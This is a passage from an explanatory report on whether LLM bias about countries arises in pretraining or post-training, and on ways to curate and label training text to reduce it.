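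The models received 79 short accounts of disputes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that entered its airspace, killing the crew. One government blames a navigation error, while the other calls the incursion deliberate. The researchers filled in the country names using 28 pairings of Australia, Canada, China, France, Indonesia, Japan, the United States and Venezuela.

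The models then had to say which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should pick China for the first question and its opponent for the second. A model that picks the same country both times is probably responding to the wording. The main results therefore cover only the 31 accounts where the answers switched in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and language. Lowering the threshold to 50% would have kept 75 accounts and left the direction of the results unchanged.

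The researchers labelled the two countries in each question A and B, and China's score is the log-odds of the model choosing its letter over the other. They averaged this score over both orders of the names, which cancels out any general tendency to answer A.

In English, Qwen's base model scored −0.15, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Its post-trained version scored +2.91. For a single choice, those scores would mean a 46% chance of picking China before post-training and 95% after.

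| Chinese model | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

The three Western models all moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. If we treat China and the West as the only sides, six of the seven families therefore shifted towards their developer's side.

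Seven families are too few to establish a general rule. If shifts in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as six to one would happen 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125). A t-test that also uses the size of each shift gives p = 0.032, but it includes GLM, whose base model Bladon and Bent exclude from their claim that base models are nearly neutral. Without GLM, the t-test gives p ≈ 0.07.

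GLM's base model treated countries far more unequally than the other six did, and post-training made it more even-handed. Bladon and Bent suspect that the base model had already been trained on instruction-style data. GLM's large shift in post-training counts as a move towards China, but the model ended up close to neutral rather than favouring China.

Yi moved against its developer's side, but this result depends on a technical choice. The model often begins an answer with an opening bracket, so the letters A and B rarely come first. When the researchers supplied the bracket themselves, Yi scored −0.72. Without it, the score was −0.22, which would have looked like a small shift towards China and meant that all seven models moved towards their developer's side.

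### How large Qwen's preference is in practice

Qwen's preference for China doesn't depend on facts about China. Among invented countries, Qwen rated Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, highest (+0.88) and Bretherland, which sounds English, lowest (−1.03). Mistral rated Bretherland highest and put Zhaodong well below neutral. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible cut its score for China on the "more justifiably" question from +3.09 to +1.37.

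The preference was much weaker when the models explained their reasoning before choosing. Qwen's score fell to +0.84. It picked China in only about half of its 60 answers, mostly because it tended to pick whichever country was labelled B. Mistral picked China in about a quarter of its answers. A user who asks for an explanation might therefore notice Mistral's bias against China more than Qwen's bias towards it.

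### The French model in French

Bladon and Bent also report that Mistral favours France when prompted in French. Its score for France rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French. Because Mistral was the only French model they tested, they present this as a single example of a language bringing out a preference for the developer's country.

Even as a single example, Mistral is weak evidence that models favor their developer's country. In French, Google's Gemma scored +0.57 for France, higher than Mistral, and four of the other five models also scored above zero. Mistral had the largest shift among the Western models because it rated France so poorly in English, which is odd if models favor their developer's country. Its English scores are also the least reliable. After post-training, Mistral put only 9% of its probability on the letters A and B in English, compared with 60% in French. Its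 base model put just 0.04% on them in English.

### What a score near zero can hide

Bladon and Bent concede that base models may hold preferences that their questions don't detect. A base model continues text, so it may treat a multiple-choice question as ordinary text and give A and B about equal odds. Post-training would then reveal an existing preference rather than create one.

Several of the paper's own results suggest that the bias enters in pretraining. All seven base models scored below zero on China. If base models had no preference, the chance that all seven would lean the same way is about 1.6%. The seven aren't independent, because their developers probably used much of the same web text, but the pretraining explanation is that models learn the bias from such shared text. Some of the scores are also more than trivial, such as Yi's −0.47, which corresponds to a 38% chance of choosing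 China.

All seven base models also scored China higher in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81. This fits Waight and colleagues' finding that commercial models describe China more favourably in Chinese, and suggests that pretraining accounts for some of that difference. Post-training didn't reliably widen it, since the average shift between languages was about the same in the base and post-trained models (p = 0.66). The Chinese translations may have contributed, because the researchers had Claude write them in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency.

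Post-training could also magnify a weak preference that the base model already had. If it multiplied every score by three, a base model at −0.3 would end at −0.9. All the Western models started slightly below zero and ended further below it, so magnification could explain their shifts just as well as loyalty could. It could also explain Yi's shift. But it can't explain Qwen's shift from −0.15 to +2.91, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a score's sign. Qwen is therefore the only strong evidence in the study that post-training can give a model a new preference. Baichuan's score also changed sign, but it ended too close to zero to count.

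The reason for Qwen's change is unknown. Alibaba may have trained it to favour China, or the preference may be a side effect of training for something else, such as helpfulness or caution on political subjects. Bladon and Bent can't tell which explanation is right, because developers disclose too little about their post-training.

### Following one model through training

Researchers can look for the origin of a bias more directly by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, including 92 from the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

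The main test uses pairs of sentences in which only one fits a stereotype, such as one describing Italy as full of lazy people and another describing it as full of diligent people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length. The test works on base models because it doesn't require the model to answer a question.

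On the benchmark that includes nationality, the overall score rose from 0.46 to 0.58 in the first 7% of pretraining. It was 0.597 at the end of pretraining and 0.597 again in the finished model. The scores on the 216 pairs about nationality changed more slowly:

| Stage of OLMo 2 1B | Nationality score | Stereotyped sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.384 | 83 of 216 |
| After 7% of pretraining | 0.509 | 110 |
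| End of pretraining | 0.532 | 115 |
| Released base model, after mid-training | 0.546 | 118 |
| After learning from example answers | 0.565 | 122 |
| Finished model | 0.579 | 125 |

Pretraining accounts for 32 of the 42 pairs added between the first row and the last, and post-training for 7. This supports the view that the bias comes mainly from pretraining and that post-training may add a little. With only 216 pairs, a score can be off by more than six percentage points by chance, so the rise in post-training may not be real.

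The starting score also shows that 0.5 isn't a true neutral point on this scale. A model with random parameters has learned nothing about nationalities, yet it favored the stereotyped sentence only 38% of the time. Something about the sentences themselves, such as their length or wording, must lower the score. The finished model may therefore be more biased than 0.579 suggests.

To check whether the stereotypes came from the corpus, Yahia and colleagues measured how strongly the words in each sentence go together in the training text:

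association = log₂ [P(both words) / (P(first word) × P(second word))].

P(both words) is the chance of finding the two words within 40 words of each other. An association of 1 means they appear together twice as often as they would if they were unrelated. From about 2,000 steps into pretraining, the model tended to prefer the stereotype in the pairs where the corpus associated the stereotyped words more strongly. This relationship changed little in later stages. This kind of learning from repetition could give Tolmark its reputation, although the researchers didn't test credibility or lawfulness.

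They also disrupted a model's processing of words such as "Italy", then partly restored it using internal activity from another version of the same model. In the post-trained version, activity from the base model worked about as well as the post-trained version's own, and the reverse was also true. This suggests that post-training mostly leaves the internal basis of these stereotypes intact. The experiment covered gender, race and profession, but not nationality. One of the models was a small Qwen 2.5, so the same company's post-training could leave social stereotypes largely unchanged and still change how a model judges China.

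Bladon and Bent's near-neutral base models may have a country bias that multiple-choice questions don't detect. During pretraining, the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 strongly preferred particular answer letters, and they scored close to zero for bias on a multiple-choice test even at stages when the sentence test showed bias. Bladon and Bent's averaging would remove a simple preference for one letter, but it can't recover a country preference that a model doesn't express through its choice of letter.

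### Models trained from scratch

An earlier experiment showed that pretraining alone can produce stereotypes. In *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024) trained six models from scratch, without post-training. Each model learned from 52 billion tokens. Five were trained on a single language (English, French, German, Italian or Spanish), and the sixth on an equal mix of all five. The researchers used software to translate two standard bias tests, and fluent speakers checked a sample of the translations.

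The single-language models preferred stereotyped sentences overall, while the multilingual model was closer to neutral in every language. Changing only the pretraining text therefore changed the bias. But the improvement may partly reflect weaker learning, since the multilingual model was trained on only a fifth as much text in each language. On a four-option reading comprehension test, it scored 27% in English, barely above guessing, compared with 32% for the English-only model. It was also better at recognising when a question had no answer in the text, but worse at finding the answer when there was one.

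### Political slant in the two kinds of data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared pretraining and post-training text. They sampled English documents from the pretraining corpora of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and from two of OLMo 3's post-training datasets. They then used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

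About 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned politically left or right, compared with 2.5% of the post-training documents. But the political documents in post-training leaned left more often. Pretraining had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In post-training, the ratio was 4.5 to 1 in the data used to train preferences between answers and 6.3 to 1 in the example answers.

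The researchers also measured the positions of the data and the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. For the data, the position on an issue is

position = (documents in favour − documents against) / (documents in favour + documents against).

The models' positions come from their repeated answers to 239 statements from European voting guides. OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as its post-trained versions, but less strongly. Across eight issues, the base model's positions correlated at 0.92 with those in its main pretraining corpus. After the model was fine-tuned on example answers, its positions correlated at 0.96 with those in the fine-tuning dataset.

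These correlations can't show which text a model learned from, because the pretraining corpora are so similar (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model's positions would probably match even a corpus it wasn't trained on. The correlations also cover only eight issues, and Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish a cause. The stronger evidence is that the base model already had the slant. This suggests that post-training can amplify what a model has learned, which is also a plausible explanation for Bladon and Bent's results with Western models.

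Counting praise and criticism of countries in post-training data in the same way would help, and it would take much less work than counting them in a web corpus. OLMo 3's example answers come to about 3 gigabytes, compared with 4 terabytes for its main pretraining corpus. A count of the preference data would have to separate the answers that training rewards from those it discourages, because a hostile remark about Tolmark in a discouraged answer would teach the model to avoid such remarks.

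### How the findings could fit together

Elbouanani and colleagues found that base models favour the West, as instruction-tuned models do. They also report a larger overall bias before instruction tuning, but their figures for this are unreliable. Waight and colleagues made Llama 2 more favourable to China by continuing its pretraining on scripted news, and the effect persisted after brief instruction tuning. Neither result fits a simple claim that geopolitical bias begins in post-training.

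The contradiction with Bladon and Bent may come partly from differences in measurement. The standardised scores used by Elbouanani and colleagues don't preserve the size of the gaps between countries, but log-odds do. Suppose a base model gives Sweden a 51% chance of being credible and Algeria 49%, and post-training moves them to 90% and 10%. The standardised scores could show the same bias in both versions, while the gap in log-odds would grow from 0.08, which is almost no bias, to 4.4. Pretraining could therefore set the order of the countries, and post-training could determine the size of the gaps between them.

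Bladon and Bent could check this by comparing how each base model and its post-trained version rank the eight countries. Similar rankings would suggest that post-training mainly magnifies bias already present in the base model. Qwen's ranking must have changed at least for China, so magnification can't be the whole explanation.

The two studies also measure different kinds of preference. A preference for wealth affects the scores of all 228 countries on Elbouanani and colleagues' list, while a preference for the developer's country might affect only one. Qwen could learn from web text that rich countries are credible, then learn in post-training to favor China in disputes. The resulting change in China's score would barely affect an average over the West and the Global South.

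Wealth doesn't seem to help a country in Bladon and Bent's disputes. Qwen's preference for China was strongest against Japan (+4.39), the United States (+4.34) and France (+4.24), and weakest against Venezuela (+1.11) and Indonesia (+0.78). If these preferences are consistent, Qwen would also favour Indonesia over Japan. The Western models favoured Indonesia over China more strongly than they favoured the United States over China. Similarly, models judged powerful countries more harshly on Elbouanani and colleagues' law task. Models may associate wealth with competence and power with aggression. If so, a test about who is to blame will rank countries differently from one about whose funding claims are credible.

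The form of the task probably matters too. In the name-swap test, the passage is supposed to determine the label, so a model only has to classify it. Bladon and Bent's accounts deliberately leave the dispute open, and the model has to take a side. Developers have an obvious reason to train models to handle political disputes, but much less reason to train them to judge how urgent a blocked aid delivery sounds. Post-training might therefore change a model's answers about disputes while barely affecting how it classifies passages.

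Model size could also explain some of the disagreement. Bladon and Bent's models have at most 9 billion parameters, while those of Elbouanani and colleagues have up to 72 billion and include a base version of Llama 3 with 70 billion. A larger base model is more likely to infer the intended task from a question. Elbouanani and colleagues also put worked examples in some prompts, which makes the task clearer to a model that only continues text.

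Pretraining and post-training aren't fully separate. Some developers include questions and answers written by other models in pretraining or mid-training data, and those models have usually been post-trained themselves. A preference that one company's raters rewarded could therefore enter another company's base model, and a curator who looks only at web pages would miss it.

The most likely explanation is that pretraining supplies broad associations between countries and qualities, while post-training affects how strongly they appear in the model's answers and can override them for particular countries. Several kinds of study support the role of pretraining, though few of them tested judgements of countries. The evidence that post-training can override these associations comes mainly from Qwen. If this explanation is right, curating pretraining text is worthwhile, but a developer would also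 have to examine the post-training data and test the finished model.

### An experiment to separate the stages

To test properly where the bias enters, researchers would train two copies of the same model, one on an ordinary corpus and one on a corpus edited to balance the judgements attached to rich and poor countries. The corpora would need the same amount of text and the same basic facts about each country. Researchers would then give both models identical post-training, test each model before and after it on the name-swap passages and the forced-choice disputes, and report raw probabilities.

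The table shows what three explanations would predict for the gap between rich and poor countries, in log-odds. The numbers are invented.

| Explanation | Base, ordinary text | Base, edited text | Post-trained, ordinary text | Post-trained, edited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining creates the gap | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Post-training creates the gap | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Post-training magnifies a gap from pretraining | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

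If the third explanation is right, the gap would look trivial in a study of base models alone, and comparing base and post-trained models would make post-training look like the cause. Yet editing the corpus would remove the gap completely. Researchers can distinguish this case from one in which post-training creates the gap only by testing the model that was pretrained on the edited corpus and then post-trained.

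The researchers would need to repeat the pretraining with several random starting points. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in their random starting point, overall bias scores varied by about 4 percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. Three starting points for each corpus would mean six pretraining runs, as many as Nie and colleagues completed with models of about 2.6 billion parameters. To test for national loyalty, the researchers could also post-train each model a second time with example answers that favour one country in disputes, and see whether its scores on the name-swap passages change as well.

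An easier first step would be to test the published OLMo 2 checkpoints on Bladon and Bent's disputes, since they suggest using staged checkpoints. Also comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, such as "China acted justifiably" and "Japan acted justifiably", would avoid relying on answer letters, which base models handle poorly. These tests could show when a preference appears in OLMo 2, but explaining Qwen's shift would require checkpoints from Alibaba's post-training.

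## Choosing, balancing and labelling the sources of text

Developers can change what a model learns about countries without editing the text itself, by choosing which documents to keep, how often to repeat them, and whether to label each one with its source. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) calls deciding which documents to keep "selection" and deciding how much of each kind to sample "reweighting". Developers usually test these choices by measuring general knowledge and reading comprehension, so their effect on a country's reputation mostly has to be inferred.

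### Setting filters separately for each language

A filter designed for English can fail badly in another language. For example, a limit on average word length has a different effect in Chinese, where words have few characters, than in German, where they have many. To build the FineWeb-2 corpus, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*FineWeb2*, 2025) tried several ways of adapting English cut-offs to other languages. One was to choose, for each language, the cut-off that removes the same fraction of text as the original rule removes in English.

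The FineWeb-2 team trained 207 small models on differently filtered text in nine languages. No single way of converting the filtering rules was best for every group of rules, so the final version combines three. Models trained on FineWeb-2 did better than those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. The team acknowledges that its tests didn't measure bias.

A curator could apply the same idea to countries. Suppose one cut-off keeps 60% of the pages about Arvenia and 40% of those about Tolmark. Separate cut-offs could keep half of each. This requires labelling each page with the country it is about, which Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) have done on a large scale in *propella-1*. Their small models label documents on 18 properties, including educational value, type of content and the countries concerned. The labelling instructions warn against guessing the country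 from the language, so an article in Spanish about Asian markets shouldn't count as Latin American.

The team has released labels for three billion documents in English and 14 other European languages. Its largest model labels a million documents in about ten hours on one modern chip. The labels agreed fairly well with those of Gemini 3 Pro (an overall score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect), but no human checked them on the test set. None of the 18 properties records whether a page praises or criticises a country.

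Equal removal rates would give Tolmark more text but might not improve its reputation. If the pages that pass are mostly news about the trial, a looser cut-off could admit more of them. Keeping the same share of each country's news, business and travel pages would be more useful. Idahl and colleagues point out that filtering for educational value, as FineWeb-Edu does, favours history and science over business, entertainment and travel, so it probably removes many ordinary descriptions of places. Their labels would make it possible to select pages by type, but they haven't yet tested whether filtering with the labels improves a model.

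Other recent filters judge many languages by a shared standard. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) uses language models to grade the educational value of text in 35 languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extends existing English classifiers to other languages without new human labels, and reports benchmark results comparable to those of earlier methods for models of up to 8 billion parameters. Setting a separate cut-off for each language would change how many pages pass such a filter, but not how it ranks them. If pages that treat poor countries as problems to solve score higher under the English standard, the Swahili corpus could be skewed towards such pages too.

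Where text is scarce, strict selection also means repeating the same text in training. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), keeping only the top tenth of Arabic pages left too little text for the planned training run, so the researchers copied those pages ten times. Any slant in those pages would be repeated too.

Filters for harmful text seem to do little to correct the imbalance between countries. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) ran seven filters on English web pages and counted the people named in the text that each removed. Before filtering, about 84% of the mentions were of Westerners and the rest were of people with post-colonial origins. A filter that favours text resembling Wikipedia removed about 15% of the Western mentions and 16% of the others, while one based on pages linked from Reddit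 removed 42% and 40%. The five filters for toxic language removed far less. These counts don't measure how favourably the text describes the people it names.

A credibility filter could add its own bias, although it sounds better suited to the problem. *News about Global North considered Truthful!* (2025) describes a "geo-political veracity gradient" in news from the Global South, and argues that AI systems for detecting fake news serve the Global North better. A developer who used such a system to choose pages might remove accurate reporting from poorer countries. Comparing the system's errors on fact-checked articles from each country would show how serious this bias is.

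### Removing or down-weighting an outlet

A curator can make decisions by publisher instead of scoring every page. Suppose ten foreign newspapers wrote 3,000 of the 10,000 sentences about Tolmark. Of those 3,000 sentences, 2,500 mention corruption, compared with 500 of the other 7,000.

| What the curator does | Sentences about Tolmark | Mentioning corruption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
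| Counts the newspapers at a fifth of their weight | 7,600 | 1,000 | 13% |
| Removes the newspapers | 7,000 | 500 | 7% |
| Removes them, but three-quarters of their text survives in copies | 9,250 | 2,375 | 26% |

Copies could therefore undo most of the benefit. The figure of three-quarters is plausible. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed from FineWeb-Edu the websites that had blocked AI crawlers, then searched for 50-word passages matching *New York Times* pages. The share of documents with a match fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, about three-quarters of its original level. Many of the remaining matches were articles republished elsewhere. State media pose the same difficulty, since Waight and colleagues found most official Chinese wording outside known government and news sites.

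Deduplication removes near-identical documents, but developers sometimes partly reverse it. For FineWeb-2, Penedo and colleagues kept one document from each group of near-copies and recorded the group's size. They then repeated some documents up to ten times, choosing the group sizes from which their filters had removed the fewest pages. In French, these were mostly intermediate sizes. The repetition improved benchmark scores, but it could also give extra weight to a news agency's report or a government script that several sites had reprinted. A curator could exempt known government scripts from the repetition.

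Removing the newspapers in the Tolmark example would also delete 500 sentences that have nothing to do with corruption, and perhaps the only record of the trial. Fan and colleagues measured how such removals affect general performance by training three models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The first used all of FineWeb-Edu. The second left out websites that had blocked crawlers by January 2025, which made up 8% of the tokens. The third also left out 1,158 news publishers, or roughly another 4%. Their average scores on ten standard tests were 42.5, 42.8 and 42.6, a negligible difference.

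Removing the news publishers didn't hurt performance on questions about political claims or changing facts either. The researchers think other sources republished or repeated the same information. Leaving out the sites that had blocked crawlers did make the model worse at facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements written to mislead it. In a separate experiment, medical publishers' text was harder to replace.

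These results are reassuring about common knowledge but less so about small countries. The models scored about 32% on a broad four-option knowledge test, where guessing would score 25%, so their scores may have been too low to reveal lost facts. The tests also did not separately measure knowledge of countries whose coverage depends on a few outlets.

The effect of removing text probably depends on whether it contained the evidence for a fact, rather than on how much was removed. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), accuracy fell when researchers removed the Persian text that contained the relevant facts, but hardly changed when they removed a similar amount of other text. *Rewriting History* (2025) also found that removing documents about a fact tends to suppress learning of it, although not always. Before dropping an outlet, a curator could list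 the facts about Tolmark that appear only there and keep the documents that contain them.

*Apertus* describes a multilingual model whose developers checked which websites had blocked popular AI crawlers by January 2025 and deleted those sites' pages, even from older crawls. They did this to respect publishers' wishes, but deleting the older pages could add to the advantage that crawler blocking already gives state-controlled media.

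### Balancing languages

Most multilingual corpora have far more English than anything else. A common way to reduce the imbalance is to sample each language in proportion to its size raised to a power α between 0 and 1:

share of language i = nᵢ^α / (n₁^α + n₂^α + …),

where nᵢ is the amount of text in language i. With α = 1 the shares stay as they are, and with α = 0 every language gets the same share.

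Suppose a corpus has 900 units of text in one language and 100 in another, and α is 0.3. Then 900^0.3 is about 7.7 and 100^0.3 is about 4.0, so the smaller language's share rises from 10% to 34%. If training still uses 1,000 units, it goes through each page in the smaller language 3.4 times on average and leaves about a quarter of the larger language's text unused.

Larger gaps in the amount of text require more repetition. K2-Horizon has 753 billion tokens of French and 17 billion tokens in four scarce Asian languages combined. If those four are counted as one language, the same formula would give them 24% of the total, which would mean repeating their text about 11 times. *Apertus* instead keeps its 1,811 languages at their natural frequencies.

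Adding more text in a language doesn't necessarily make a dataset more neutral. Penedo and colleagues found that in 70% of the 1,868 language-script pairs in FineWeb-2, more than half of the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Repeating these documents would teach a model more of the language but little about how its speakers see other countries.

Balancing can also amplify state media, which supply a much larger share of pages in Turkmen than in Russian. Suppose state outlets wrote 8% of the text in the smaller language of the example and 1% in the larger one. Raising the smaller language from 10% to 34% of the corpus would double state media's overall share, from 1.7% to 3.4%. A curator should therefore check the largest publishers in each small language before balancing.

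Nie and colleagues trained a less stereotyped multilingual model, which is some evidence for balancing, but its five languages were all large European ones.

### Balancing countries

Balancing the languages in a dataset doesn't balance the countries it covers. Halving the weight of English would halve its sentences about both Sweden and Algeria, so the contrast between the two countries in English text would stay the same. A curator who wants to balance countries needs to know which countries each page is about, whatever its language.

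Even then, repeating text about a country wouldn't change its associations. If 3,000 of 10,000 sentences about Tolmark mention corruption, including every sentence three times gives 9,000 out of 30,000, which is still 30%, so a next-word predictor would learn the same probability as before. The extra weight could still help a country with very little text, to which a model might otherwise apply a neighbour's reputation. Documents that mention several countries are harder to reweight, because repeating an article about a border war to help one side also repeats it for the other.

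To change the association, a curator has to change the mix of subjects within each country's text. Bringing Tolmark's 30% down to Arvenia's 5% means giving sentences about corruption a weight w such that

3,000w / (3,000w + 7,000) = 0.05,

which makes w about 0.12. In other words, the curator would keep roughly one such sentence in eight. Ideally, the surviving sentences would still cover every event.

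This is fair to Tolmark because the two countries are equally corrupt. If Tolmark really had six times as much bribery, the same weight would hide a true difference. A curator therefore needs a measurement of each country's bribery rate. Even then, the curator has to choose a target share and defend it, because the rate doesn't determine how often text ought to mention bribery.

Adding bland sentences about Tolmark would dilute the association without deleting anything, but it might damage the model's knowledge. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* found that a model's recall got worse after it was trained on neutral Persian sentences that repeatedly mentioned names. The researchers suggest that the model may have formed a shallow representation of each name that weakened what it had learned in English, or that the repetitive text caused the decline. Adding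 real documents on neglected subjects would be safer.

### How a provenance label works

Provenance labels identify the source of each document without removing any text. Suppose every document begins with its web address. In the Tolmark example, 2,500 of the ten newspapers' 3,000 sentences mention corruption, so the model learns to expect corruption in 83% of sentences that follow one of their addresses and 7% of sentences elsewhere. The association between Tolmark and corruption then depends on whether the text comes from those newspapers, rather than on Tolmark's name alone.

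If a user then asks about Tolmark without giving a source, a well-trained model has to average over the sources it has seen:

0.3 × 0.83 + 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.30.

That is the same 30% as before labelling. A label therefore separates the newspapers' view from the rest but doesn't remove it from the model's default answer. To get a different answer, the developer or user has to supply a label, and so choose whose description of Tolmark to follow.

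A model may also work poorly without a label if every document it trained on had one. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, address this with a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, the name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org, comes before each document. The model is given the name but isn't trained to predict it. For the last 10%, documents appear without labels, so the model learns to work without them.

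The researchers trained models of 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of English web text and averaged their scores on ten standard tests.

| Training text | Average score without a label at use |
|---|---|
| No labels | 55.7 |
| Labels throughout | 50.3 |
| Labelled and unlabelled text mixed, 90% and 10% | 56.4 |
| Labels for 90% of training, then none (MeCo) | 56.7 |

Training without labels needed 240 billion tokens to match MeCo's score. Users could also change the model's behaviour by supplying labels. On a common-sense test without worked examples, MeCo scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia website before the question, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. With Wikipedia's address before the text, MeCo was several times less likely to produce toxic output than the standard model generating text in the ordinary way.

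Even meaningless labels can help in training. When the researchers replaced each website's name with a random string, the average score stayed at 56.7. They conclude that labels help mainly by grouping documents. Labels with only the ending of the address, such as "org", worked less well, which suggests that a country ending such as ".jp" might be too coarse to separate one publisher's views from another's.

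Gao and colleagues tested for toxicity but not for bias between countries. A toxicity classifier detects insults and obscenity, so it would probably not flag a polite sentence calling Tolmark's ministries untrustworthy. Using Wikipedia's address does not guarantee neutral judgements either, because Köksal and colleagues found a harsher tone towards some nationalities in text that came mostly from Wikipedia.

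### MAPLE

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) studied labels that include countries. They used an English news corpus of about 27 million articles from 18 countries and territories. The labelled version of each article began with its web address, country of publication and continent. The unlabelled version had only the title and text. Every model trained on 41.9 billion tokens.

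The researchers trained ten models with 500 million parameters each. Eight specialised in one continent, with a labelled and an unlabelled model each for Africa, America, Asia and Europe. The other two, one labelled and one unlabelled, were trained on text from all four. The researchers repeated this design with 1 billion parameters and trained 13 more models of that size to test particular labels and the effect of leaving out continents. They also trained two worldwide models with 3 billion parameters.

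They then gave the specialised models unseen articles with and without labels, and measured perplexity on the text itself. Each model predicted news from its own continent better than news from elsewhere. Perplexity was lowest when labels were used in both training and inference. A label at inference seemed to contribute more than labels in training alone. The labelled worldwide model did better than the unlabelled one on every continent, and at 500 million parameters it came close to the labelled specialised models.

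A further check at 1 billion parameters, using a different model design, shows what happens when the labels disappear:

| Model | Perplexity with labels at use | Perplexity without labels at use |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 9.33 | 10.45 |
| Trained without labels | 9.85 | 9.97 |

When the text had no labels at inference, the model trained with labels had higher perplexity than the one trained without them. MeCo ends its training with a phase on unlabelled text, which MAPLE lacks, and such a phase might have prevented this.

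The researchers also wrote questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. They put each of 1,700 questions to the model twice, each time with a different country's label, and counted how often it preferred the right country's answer both times. Without labels, the two prompts were identical, so the model could not get both right and the rate was necessarily zero.

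| Model size | Labels only at use | Labels in training and at use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Training with labels helped, but by less than three percentage points. Most of the switching came from naming the country in the prompt, which users can do with any model. Each model was trained only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

Labelling text with its web address alone gave nearly all the improvement in perplexity. Web addresses identify the publisher, and about 43% also contained some sign of the country, such as ".uk". Labels couldn't make up for missing text. When the team left a continent's text out of the training data, the model predicted that continent's news less well, with or without labels.

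Some tests concerned opinions and social norms. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained and tested with labels scored 8.4 points higher than the model trained and tested without them on a survey of opinions in different countries, and 5.1 points higher on judging what is acceptable in different cultures. These tests measure whether a model can predict what people in a country think, not whether it describes the country favourably.

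### What labels might do to a stereotype

Neither study measured how favourably a model judges countries, so the idea that labels could reduce reputational stereotypes is an inference from how labels work. The inference is reasonable because both studies found that a model can learn to associate different answers with different sources. But the MAPLE paper warns that careless use of labels could reinforce coarse geographic stereotypes.

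This could happen, for example, because a country label records where an article was published, and much of a country's news is about itself. If Tolmark's newspapers investigate corruption at home, the label "Tolmark" will come to predict text about corruption, and the model may associate the two more closely than before. Mukherjee and colleagues found that about 76% of a sample of African articles fell under one broad theme, development and society, compared with 57–63% elsewhere. A model could learn to associate African labels with that theme. Where the government controls the press, the country's label could instead lead the model to produce official praise.

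Labelling text by its publisher's address avoids some of this confusion, and researchers could measure how much by testing existing MAPLE models. They could swap the country named in a passage and vary the source label independently. The labels would be working as intended if changing the source label shifted the model's verdict, while changing the country shifted it less than in a model trained without labels. The corpus includes Britain and Nigeria, so the test could compare rich and poor countries, but it would be much less useful for studying geopolitical alignment because the corpus has no newspapers from Russia or mainland China.

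Labelling the whole web would be harder than labelling a news archive. Most crawled pages have a web address, but Al Ghussin and colleagues could use addresses to assign a country to only a quarter of FineWeb documents. An address also identifies the site that published a copy, which may not be where the text came from. If a cookery blog reprinted a government script, the text would carry the blog's label, and the model would learn to attribute the government's view to the blog.

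## Editing and annotating what the text says about countries

Besides choosing and labelling sources, a curator can edit the sentences in them, for example by swapping one country's name for another, or mark sentences that stereotype a country. Once the model has been trained, a developer can train it further on examples chosen to correct its errors. Researchers developed many of these methods for gender bias, and few have tried them on countries.

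### Swapping names in the training text

Counterfactual substitution grew out of a method that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2018 to reduce gender bias. They copied a corpus, swapped gendered words in the copy using 124 pairs such as "man" and "woman", and trained on both versions. If the original had a woman cleaning a kitchen, the copy had a man cleaning it, so a model would associate cleaning equally with both. A stricter version left a gendered word alone if it referred to a named person, so that Queen Elizabeth, for example, would not become a king.

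Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, pointed out two problems. Doubling a corpus gives it unnatural statistics, since almost every word then occurs an even number of times. Exempting named people can also strengthen a bias. If a text describes Tom as a powerful executive and refers to him as "he", both versions keep the "he", and the link between men and power appears twice. Their own method has three steps:

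1. Pair 2,500 common male first names with 2,500 female ones that are about as frequent and as typical of one sex.
2. Go through the corpus and select each document with a probability of one half.
3. In the selected documents, swap every gendered word and every paired name. Leave the other documents as they are.

They tested this on simple models that represent each word as a list of numbers. Across three stereotype tests on two corpora, the average bias (Cohen's d) fell from about 1.6 to 0.95, which is still large by the usual standard.

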